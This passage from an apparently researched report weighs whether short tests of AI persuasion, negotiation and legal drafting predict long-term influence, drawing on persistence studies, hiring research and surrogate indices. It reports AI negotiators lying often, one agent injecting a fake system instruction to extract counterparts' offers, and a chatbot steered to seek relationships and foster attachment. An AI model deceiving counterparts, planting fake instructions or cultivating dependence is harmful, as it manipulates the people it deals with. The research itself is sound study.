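The figure of a third depends on how the researchers measured persistence. They compared each person's immediate change with the change that remained more than a month later, and found that every point of immediate change predicted 0.34 points at follow-up. In their simulations, this method detected persistence in 85% of the scenarios, compared with 41% for a direct comparison of the groups. But it also picks up changes that the bot didn't cause. If someone reconsidered a candidate just because a survey asked about him, the method would count that as lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues think this is very unlikely, because only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements. When they compared the groups directly, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but that was statistically indistinguishable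 from zero. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the randomised comparison alone doesn't establish that the effect on candidate preference lasted.

About 16% of participants didn't return for the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that these people had fully returned to their old views, the estimated share of the initial shift that lasted fell from 34% to 25%. It would have fallen only to about 29% if the missing people had initially changed as much as everyone else, so they may have changed more. Even at 34%, the remaining shift is less than one point. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

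### Debate champions and canvassers, months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated a policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

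The researchers traced this lead mainly to the amount of information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Much institutional persuasion happens more slowly than live chat. An organisation with 60 days to comment on a proposed rule has time to write as much as an AI would, so the AI might not have the same lead there.

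In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone to a follow-up survey. About 69% of the people from the three attitude experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. People from the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away.

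| Outcome | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, straight afterwards | 12.9 points | 7.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Attitude, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (not significant) | 1.5 points |
| Donation, straight afterwards | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence | 14.7 pence |
| Donation, about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable | 1.4 pence (not significant) |

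The side that was ahead on attitudes in the immediate test was still ahead months later, but its lead in points had shrunk by almost three-quarters. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%, though the human figure is too imprecise to show that their influence faded faster. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis plan beforehand. Participants in the AI and human groups returned at similar rates. If everyone who didn't return had reverted completely, the AI's remaining effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

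An evaluator with only a one-month follow-up could easily have made a poor forecast. If 40% of an effect survives each month, only about 1% remains after five months, far less than the 14% of the AI's effect that remained after a longer period. Assuming that the 40% left after one month would last indefinitely gives an estimate almost three times too high. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

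### Ten questions with the same persuader

Lobbyists and advocates usually talk to the same people many times, which could make up for the fading. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total is 10 points after the first conversation and 14 after the second, and it eventually levels off just below 17. At that stage, almost 7 points remain when the next conversation begins. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first.

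In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On each question, the partner had instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker.

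Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each later question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become more or less persuasive over the quiz. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about seven points ahead of the humans from the first experiment and lost nearly all of that lead by the end.

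Participants took each quiz in a single session, and Claude's chats averaged about two turns per question. The researchers didn't contact participants later, so the decline shows how people reacted over ten brief exchanges with the same persuader, not how their beliefs changed over weeks.

The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they became less likely to agree with Claude afterwards, and agreement fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and the AI's repetitive style may also have put people off. But the result fits the trust model in which one failed check lowers an official's belief that a group is reliable.

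A single conversation can hide this harm from being wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The quiz takers could spot false claims more easily because they often knew the right answer already. An official with expert staff and months to check a submission might also catch false claims, so the tactics that score best in a ten-minute test could damage an advocate's reputation later.

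### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Repeated contact can also change how people feel about the AI system itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this using five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model made by Meta. The researchers created the versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers applied to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences and to try to build a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

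The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions. Each person talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional topics or about British policy debates. About 89% completed the study. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The researchers looked for a split between liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting, the desire to continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

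In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had gradually tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the formal ones. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month for everyone, but more steeply for people using those versions. People also felt less and less that the AI understood them.

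Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the study ending. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

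Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of the participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Each person's trend rests on a limited number of noisy ratings, so some people would fall into this group by chance. The difference between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimated one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Attachment peaked at a moderately friendly setting, not the friendliest one. Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

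A one-day test would have overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions almost threefold and probably missed their effect on future demand. After four weeks, people who had used those versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than people who had used the formal ones. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

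The results are less informative about trust between an official and an adviser. Participants didn't find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful, and the study never required them to depend on the AI when it could harm them. Each person also talked with the AI for only two or three hours over the whole month. The researchers measured attachment while contact continued and at its end, so how long it lasts afterwards is unknown.

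### From a changed mind to a changed decision

How much fading matters depends on when people have to act. People in the canvassing experiment donated money, even though the effect was undetectable four and a half months later. A conversation that changes someone's mind for a month could lead them to sign, vote or comment before a 60-day deadline, and the record would remain after they changed their mind back. But supporters of the window-cord campaign had to stay committed for more than nine years. Evaluators therefore need to time the follow-up to the decision, because a result measured ten months later could understate influence over a vote held within a week.

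Changes in people's attitudes may also be a poor guide to what they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier work showing that an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The paper's own donation test involved only £1, while an official who changes position may risk a career or an alliance.

The follow-up surveys described here measured change in individuals, but didn't record whether people who changed their minds went on to persuade colleagues, join an organisation or alter a decision. People's new views could fade while the social effects grew, if early supporters brought in others as in Granovetter's crowd. The new views could also last for years without any wider effect, if the people who held them had no say in the decision or waited for others to act first.

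An experiment could measure some of these effects by randomising whole groups instead of individuals. Researchers could offer persuasive conversations to a few consenting members in some branches of a professional association and none in other branches. Months later, they could survey the members who had never talked with the AI and compare how the branches voted. Like the music market experiment, this study would need many separate groups, so it would cost far more than an online survey.

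## Do tests of negotiation, persuasion and legal drafting add up to influence?

Some persuasion studies have followed people for months, but tests of negotiation and legal drafting normally end as soon as there is a deal or a document to score. Psychologists who study hiring have long faced a similar problem, because employers also use short tests to predict how someone will perform over years.

### How far a correlation of 0.3 goes

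Predictive validity is how well test scores predict a later outcome. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. If lobbyists' scores on a negotiation test have a correlation of 0.3 with their influence five years later, differences in scores account for 9% of the variation in influence (0.3² = 0.09).

If scores and influence both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer in a random pair of lobbyists will be the more influential one about 60% of the time. A lobbyist who scores two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%, still has a 26% chance of below-average influence.

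A correlation of 0.3 is useful to someone who makes many choices. An employer who hired the top 10% of scorers would get people whose influence averaged half a standard deviation above the mean. The correlation is much less useful for a decision about a single AI system. It also doesn't measure absolute levels of influence, since it would still be 0.3 if all 1,000 lobbyists became twice as influential. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs other evidence.

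### What hiring tests predict

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring tests are useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Earlier estimates were too high because of how psychologists had corrected for range restriction. Employers see the job performance only of the people they hire, and if they hire by test score, those people's scores are fairly similar, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half of applicants by score shrinks the standard deviation of scores to 60% of its original size, so a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would appear as about 0.33 among those hired.

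Earlier researchers had applied large corrections of this kind to many studies that needed little or none. The authors' follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the old and new estimates:

| Hiring method | Estimate from 1998 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
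| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These are averages, and validity varies a lot between workplaces. The validity of structured interviews probably falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Methods designed around a particular job tended to predict better than tests of general traits, which is a reason to prefer a realistic negotiation exercise to a general intelligence score. The method most like an AI component test is the work sample, in which an applicant does part of the job.

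About 80% of the studies behind such estimates tested people who already had the job, instead of testing applicants and waiting to see how they did, so the table is limited evidence of how well tests predict performance years later. How quickly validity falls depends on how much people and jobs change. If the qualities behind good performance correlated at 0.9 from one year to the next, a validity of 0.33 could fall to about 0.2 after five years. With a correlation of 0.98, it would fall only to 0.3. Both correlations are hypothetical, and estimating the real ones would require testing people once and then measuring their work repeatedly.

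### Bargaining for a score

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from negotiation courses for business students. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds about a salary, a property price or a licence. Each has private instructions, including what it would get by walking away. A formula converts the final contract into a payoff for each side, so the test needs no human judge. The researchers measure the size of the "pie", which is the total the two sides gain over walking away, and how the sides divide it.

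In one job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of trained students reached deals worth 87% of the maximum joint value on average, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%. When GPT-5 bargained directly with students in other exercises, it matched or outperformed them, even though the students had just been taught the kind of bargaining that one of the exercises required.

Zhu and colleagues also used the transcripts to estimate how often models lied. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, but in the single or low double digits for xAI's models. Because the payoff depends only on the contract, a lie can reduce it only if the other side reacts within six rounds.

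A negotiation score can also depend on whether it counts delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95% of the available value. After subtracting the value lost to delay, the share captured fell to 66%, compared with 96% for a theoretical benchmark of perfectly rational bargaining. The agents took about three rounds, while the benchmark took little more than one.

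In the largest of these tests, an online competition in February 2025, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues asked people from dozens of countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The agents all ran on the same model and negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that they bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored how much value the agents created, how much they claimed for themselves and what impression they made on their counterparts.

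Another language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and generally did better. Dominant agents won more points when they reached a deal, but created less value with the other side. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Its counterparts often walked away. "Therapist 2.0", which built rapport first and then used what it had learned to bargain hard, did well on every main measure.

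These are correlations among prompts that people wrote themselves. Someone who thinks to include warmth may also write better instructions in general, so adding a friendly sentence to a poor prompt might not help.

The agent that claimed the most value sent its counterparts a message disguised as a system instruction. It asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. Other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst 4% in the competition. That bad impression lowered the agent's overall ranking, but because each score came from a single encounter, it couldn't lose the agent any future business. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest further research on repeated negotiations between agents with memories.

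In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent one week buying and selling real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company ran four copies of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a substantial difference when the median price was $12.

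Yet the people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus rated theirs. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Unlike dominance in the competition, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, but Anthropic's market wasn't especially competitive. The employees swapped their goods and filled in a survey, but Anthropic didn't report whether anyone's reputation among colleagues changed afterwards.

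### How negotiators felt, and what they did next

Negotiation researchers measure "subjective value", which covers people's feelings about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu identified these four parts by asking students, practitioners and members of the public what mattered to them in a negotiation (*What do people value when they negotiate?*, 2006).

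Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people who had negotiated a job offer, then surveyed them again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes. An evaluator who scored only the contract could not have usefully predicted how the relationship would develop.

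Good feelings may not have caused the later satisfaction, since a cheerful person may rate both a negotiation and a job highly. Intending to leave a job also isn't the same as leaving it. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) used a firmer outcome in an experiment with two rounds of bargaining. People who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, even after adjusting for their earlier economic results. They were also keener to face the same counterpart again, whereas doing well economically in the first round made no such difference.

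The pattern can reverse when the counterpart changes. An MIT Sloan article describes later work by Curhan and William Becker on a series of one-off negotiations with different people, in which good feelings from one negotiation usually led to a worse result in the next. A lobbyist deals with some officials repeatedly and some opponents only once, so the same test score could be a good sign in one relationship and a bad sign in another.

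This makes the competition's impression scores more interesting, because they measured something that has predicted people's later attitudes. But AI agents gave those ratings, and someone would have to show that an AI agent's stated satisfaction predicts a person's. Satisfaction alone can also mislead. The Anthropic employees were equally satisfied with better and worse deals, so their satisfaction might have predicted whether they'd use the service again without showing that they were losing money.

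### Contracts and court papers

In September 2025 LegalBenchmarks.ai, which tests legal AI tools, compared 13 of them with lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer and 56.7% for lawyers overall, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). If the best tool and the best lawyer both attempted all 30 tasks, the tool's lead was a single draft, 22 to 21.

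The test scored reliability, usefulness and how well each product supported drafting, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025). Decoder.ca's *Study Finds AI Surpasses Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025) reported that lawyers took an average of 12 minutes per draft. A contract may stay in force for years before anyone disputes a clause, and by then its quality depends on events that the drafter had to foresee.

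A more recent Japanese test, *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), separates drafting from reviewing. In the drafting task, a model writes a whole contract from a list of agreed terms and is scored on whether the contract implements each term consistently. In the reviewing task, it sees one clause from the other side and must list the risks, suggest negotiating points and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 grades these answers by the share of points from an official commentary that they cover. Extra training on contracts raised the specialised model's drafting score to 0.829, the best result for an openly available model, but left its reviewing score at 0.240. Opus itself scored only 0.478 on reviewing. The two scales aren't comparable, but the training that improved drafting did not improve reviewing, and a negotiator needs both.

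*PLawBench* (2026) includes drafting complaints and defences for court cases, and an AI judge scores the answers against a rubric. To choose the judge, the researchers compared several models' scores with those of at least three human experts per answer. The model they chose agreed with the experts more closely than the other models did on two kinds of legal task, but not on drafting. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which tests four small models on 22 types of contract clause, warns that a clause can look polished and complete without being good legal work.

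In court, an opponent also looks for errors, as the manufacturers' lawyers did in the window-cord case. A rubric could have counted the withheld incident reports as an error, but only if its writers had thought of them.

### Adding, multiplying and substituting

Even with perfect component scores, an evaluator would still need a rule for combining them. If skills add, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If they multiply, as in the five-step formula for the window-cord campaign, one bad weakness can sink the whole effort. If they substitute for one another, any one of them may be enough. With two skills whose chances of success are $p_1$ and $p_2$, simple versions of the three rules are

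$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad p_1p_2, \qquad 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one is excellent at negotiating and poor at drafting, while the other is mediocre at both:

| Rule | Negotiating 0.9, drafting 0.2 | Both 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Multiplying | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Substituting | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Hiring research provides the best evidence for adding test results together. Sackett and colleagues combined up to five methods, including structured interviews, mental ability tests and integrity tests, and calculated the validity (correlation with job performance) of every possible combination. The combinations averaged 0.47, higher than any single method in their revised list. Another test adds less the more it overlaps with the others. Five tests with a validity of 0.3 each would reach 0.67 together if they were unrelated,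 but only 0.39 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5.

Job performance suits this rule because a manager can rate someone highly overall despite a weakness in one area. Some stages of a legal campaign leave less room for compensation. However persuasive the window-cord petitioners were, they couldn't make up for a federal rule that the court found unlawful. But if the goal was safer blinds rather than a federal rule, the industry's own revised standard was a partial substitute, so skill at persuading manufacturers could partly replace skill at persuading regulators.

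### Ten requirements at 0.9 each

Suppose a campaign has ten requirements and an AI system has a 90% chance of meeting each. If they are independent and all necessary, the chance of meeting all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A system that looks very capable on every component test would fail about two campaigns in three. But this figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show:

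| Change to the example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One independent retry at each requirement | 90% |
| One retry at each, which works only 30% of the time | 48% |
| Half of campaigns are easier (0.98 per requirement), half harder (0.82) | 48% |
| Human partners rescue half of all failures | 60% |
| Opponents mobilise near the end, cutting the last chance to 0.5 | 19% |
| The system cannot meet one requirement at all | 0% |
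| A human partner meets that one, with a 90% chance | 35% |

Retries help most when failures are accidental. If a system fails because it misunderstands the law, its second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. METR's results are discouraging, since repeated runs on the same task usually ended the same way. For some requirements, the campaigner also gets only one attempt or must wait years for another.

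In the fourth row, the average chance of meeting each requirement is still 0.9, but successes are correlated, so more campaigns meet all ten requirements. Successes could occur together because one underlying ability supports several skills, or because a sympathetic official makes every step easier. If a system always met either all ten requirements or none, its chance of success would be 90%.

Human partners matter most when the AI system cannot succeed alone, such as when a case needs a party with the right to sue. Testing the system by itself would give a product of zero, while an organisation using it might have the same 35% chance as before. Partners can also cause new failures, for instance by leaving a coalition or rejecting good advice.

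Small errors in the component scores matter too. If a system passes 27 of 30 test items, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 74% to 97%. Using the bottom of that range for all ten requirements gives a campaign a 5% chance of success, and using the top gives 70%. Random errors in ten separate tests would partly cancel out, but errors caused by every test being easier than the real work would not.

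### Ruling out abilities and ranking systems

A poor score can rule out an ability only if the test brought out the best the system could do. Zhu and colleagues tested their models with and without a harness, software that made them keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 created 80% of the possible joint value in the job-offer exercise, significantly less than the students. With it, the model created 90%, statistically indistinguishable from the students' result. An evaluator who tested only the version without the harness could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't match the students, even though users might be able to improve it in an afternoon.

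If a system still fails at a skill after repeated attempts with good tools, that is evidence that it can't perform the skill well alone. Whether this limits its influence depends on how different skills combine to produce influence, since a user could supply the missing skill or choose an approach that doesn't need it.

Component tests are better at ranking systems on the skill itself. Because Anthropic assigned models at random, its results are good evidence that Opus was the better bargainer in that market, and the business-school exercises could separate many of the models. But ranking by money may give a different order from ranking by relationships. The competition's trickster came first for value claimed and near the bottom for the impression it left. If the results from job offers apply to lobbying, the ranking by relationships could better predict what happens a year later.

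Tests of negotiation, legal drafting and persuasion stop at the deal, the document or a survey soon afterwards, so their scores alone can't show whether a system will have long-term influence. Measuring how well the scores predict influence across AI systems would require many systems and a later measure of influence for each. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and added a few newer ones along the way, but had 13 left after screening them and removing near-duplicates. With 13 systems, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.30 to 0.73. Researchers would need about 85 systems for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and developers would have replaced many of those systems within the year. Researchers could use far fewer systems if they randomly assigned them to many organisations, because each organisation would supply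 its own result.

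## Using early indicators to predict late outcomes

An evaluator could let a campaign start, measure its early effects and use them to predict later ones, rather than testing the actor's skill beforehand. Doctors and economists often work this way, because a trial that followed every patient to death or every pupil to retirement would finish too late to be useful. Their successes are the strongest evidence that a few months of data can predict outcomes several years later.

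### What a surrogate has to capture

An early measurement can be correlated with a later outcome and still be a bad substitute for it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter condition, now called the Prentice criterion. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must give them no further information about the outcome. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the later outcome, then

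$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome. Otherwise a treatment could improve the surrogate without changing anything that matters.

In an invented example, an agency invites 30% of advocacy groups back within a year of their first meeting. Of those groups, 60% later influence one of its decisions, compared with 20% of the rest, so the overall share is 32%. A training programme that raises repeat invitations to 50% should raise the overall share to 40% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2). This prediction is right only if trained and untrained groups with the same invitation record have the same chance of influence.

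Prentice stressed that a measurement can be a good surrogate for some treatments but not for others. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs, which protect the heart in a different way. Smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of health education, but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent the cancer directly.

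### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. They use an experiment that has only early results so far, plus older records of other people whose early and late results are both known. The procedure has three steps:

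1. In the older records, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's backgrounds.
2. Use the formula to predict a late outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

In a randomised experiment with a simple linear formula, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_k \gamma_k \left(\bar{S}_{k,\text{treated}} - \bar{S}_{k,\text{control}}\right),$$

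where the bracket is the treatment's effect on early outcome $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that outcome has in the formula. Suppose a teaching method raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each reading point predicts 1 point more, the method should raise graduation by 4 points.

The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for background, the treated and control groups differ only in their treatment. Randomisation ensures this. Surrogacy is the Prentice criterion applied to all the early outcomes together. Comparability means that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same pattern of late outcomes in the experiment as in the older records. Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability until they have some late outcomes from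 the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a job-assistance programme for Californian welfare recipients. A randomised trial that began in Riverside in the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and tried to predict it from Riverside's early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, using a formula fitted to the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

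| Early data used | Average effect so far | Predicted nine-year effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | −5.3 |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 points | 3.3 points | −3.1 |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 points | 4.7 points | −1.7 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | −0.3 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | +0.1 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within about 5% of the true effect. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would last would have given nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. Some of the index's accuracy was automatic, since the early data already included six of the 36 quarters in the outcome. But the index was also accurate for the other 30 quarters, where its estimate implied an average effect of about 5.0 points and the true average was about 5.3.

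Without the nine-year data, though, researchers would not have known that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. The withheld data also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, but comparability failed. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 percentage points less than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The prediction was accurate anyway, but it relied heavily on both assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. With surrogacy but without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include negative and positive effects, so researchers couldn't tell from either whether the programme had helped or harmed people.

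Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. An evaluator could then choose one with a good record for the kind of programme being evaluated.

### Hundreds of online experiments

Technology companies already have something like this library, because they run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked predictions for 1,098 test groups from experiments at Netflix. About 95% of the time, predictions from the first 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the effects measured on day 63.

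The early predictions were less reliable for deciding what to launch. They identified 65% of the changes that the day-63 results would have supported launching. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on scoring such early measures, about one in five early recommendations to launch lacked later support (79% precision). A high rate of agreement can hide these errors when most changes make no clear difference. If only 10% of changes deserved a launch, never launching anything would be right 90% of the time.

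*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success. After one month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting people by early revenue alone did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. The participants largely agreed that effects often change in size after a short experiment but rarely change direction. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find one. If the same is true of influence, a test lasting a few months could often show which of two AI systems would do better, even if it couldn't show by how much. But Sigerson and colleagues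 also note that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so there is seldom long-term data on them.

Relative to the length of the early period, these studies also predicted much less far ahead than a short AI evaluation would have to. The final measurement came at 4.5 times the length of the early period at Netflix, six times in Riverside and 18 times in the revenue study. For a one-day test used to predict the outcome of a ten-year campaign, the ratio would be about 3,650. The studies' successes are good reason to think that one or two years of data could replace ten, but they provide little evidence about whether an afternoon of data could.

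### Heart drugs and search advertisements

Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving patients either a placebo or a drug that had already suppressed their irregular beats. The drugs looked successful by that measure, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

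The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that deaths from irregular heart rhythms were 3.6 times as likely with the drugs. The drugs evidently suppressed the common irregular beats while making fatal ones more likely, so patients with equally regular heartbeats had different chances of survival depending on their treatment, which violates the Prentice criterion. The review also warns that doctors have applied CAST's result too widely, to heart patients unlike the high-risk group in the trial. A surrogate's success or failure in one setting may not carry over to another.

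In Google's case, the early measurement was misleading because users learned from experience. A search page with more advertisements gets more clicks at first, but users who find the advertisements disappointing gradually stop looking at them. Suppose a change initially raises clicks by 6%, and users then become 8% less likely to click. Clicks end up at 1.06 × 0.92, or about 0.975, of their original level, a loss of about 2.5%.

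Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found a way to separate what users learn from the immediate effect. They showed two groups of users different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicking after the switch reflected what users had learned. To track this learning as it happened, they also compared users who had seen the new version for weeks with users who saw it only that day. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

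Google's researchers then found a better surrogate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that predicts users' learned responses from early measures of quality, such as an advertisement's relevance and the quality of the page it links to. Changes to the page's design were much harder to model, and each long study added only one data point.

Sigerson and colleagues say that effects rarely change direction, but they list content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then rose above the control group's within three months. Institutional influence may resemble these exceptions more than an ordinary website change, because officials also learn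 from experience whose work is worth reading.

### Possible early indicators of influence

An indicator of influence should depend on what other people choose to do after dealing with a group. Four candidates are:

| Indicator | Why it might predict influence | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat invitations | An official who has seen the group's work asks for more | Officials may invite a group only to hear from every side |
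| Returning co-signatories | Allies who could leave support the group again | Signing a letter costs little |
| Referrals | Someone risks their own good name by recommending the group | Friends may recommend one another regardless of quality |
| Unprompted citations | Strangers rely on the work without being asked | Writers may copy a citation or cite the work to attack it |

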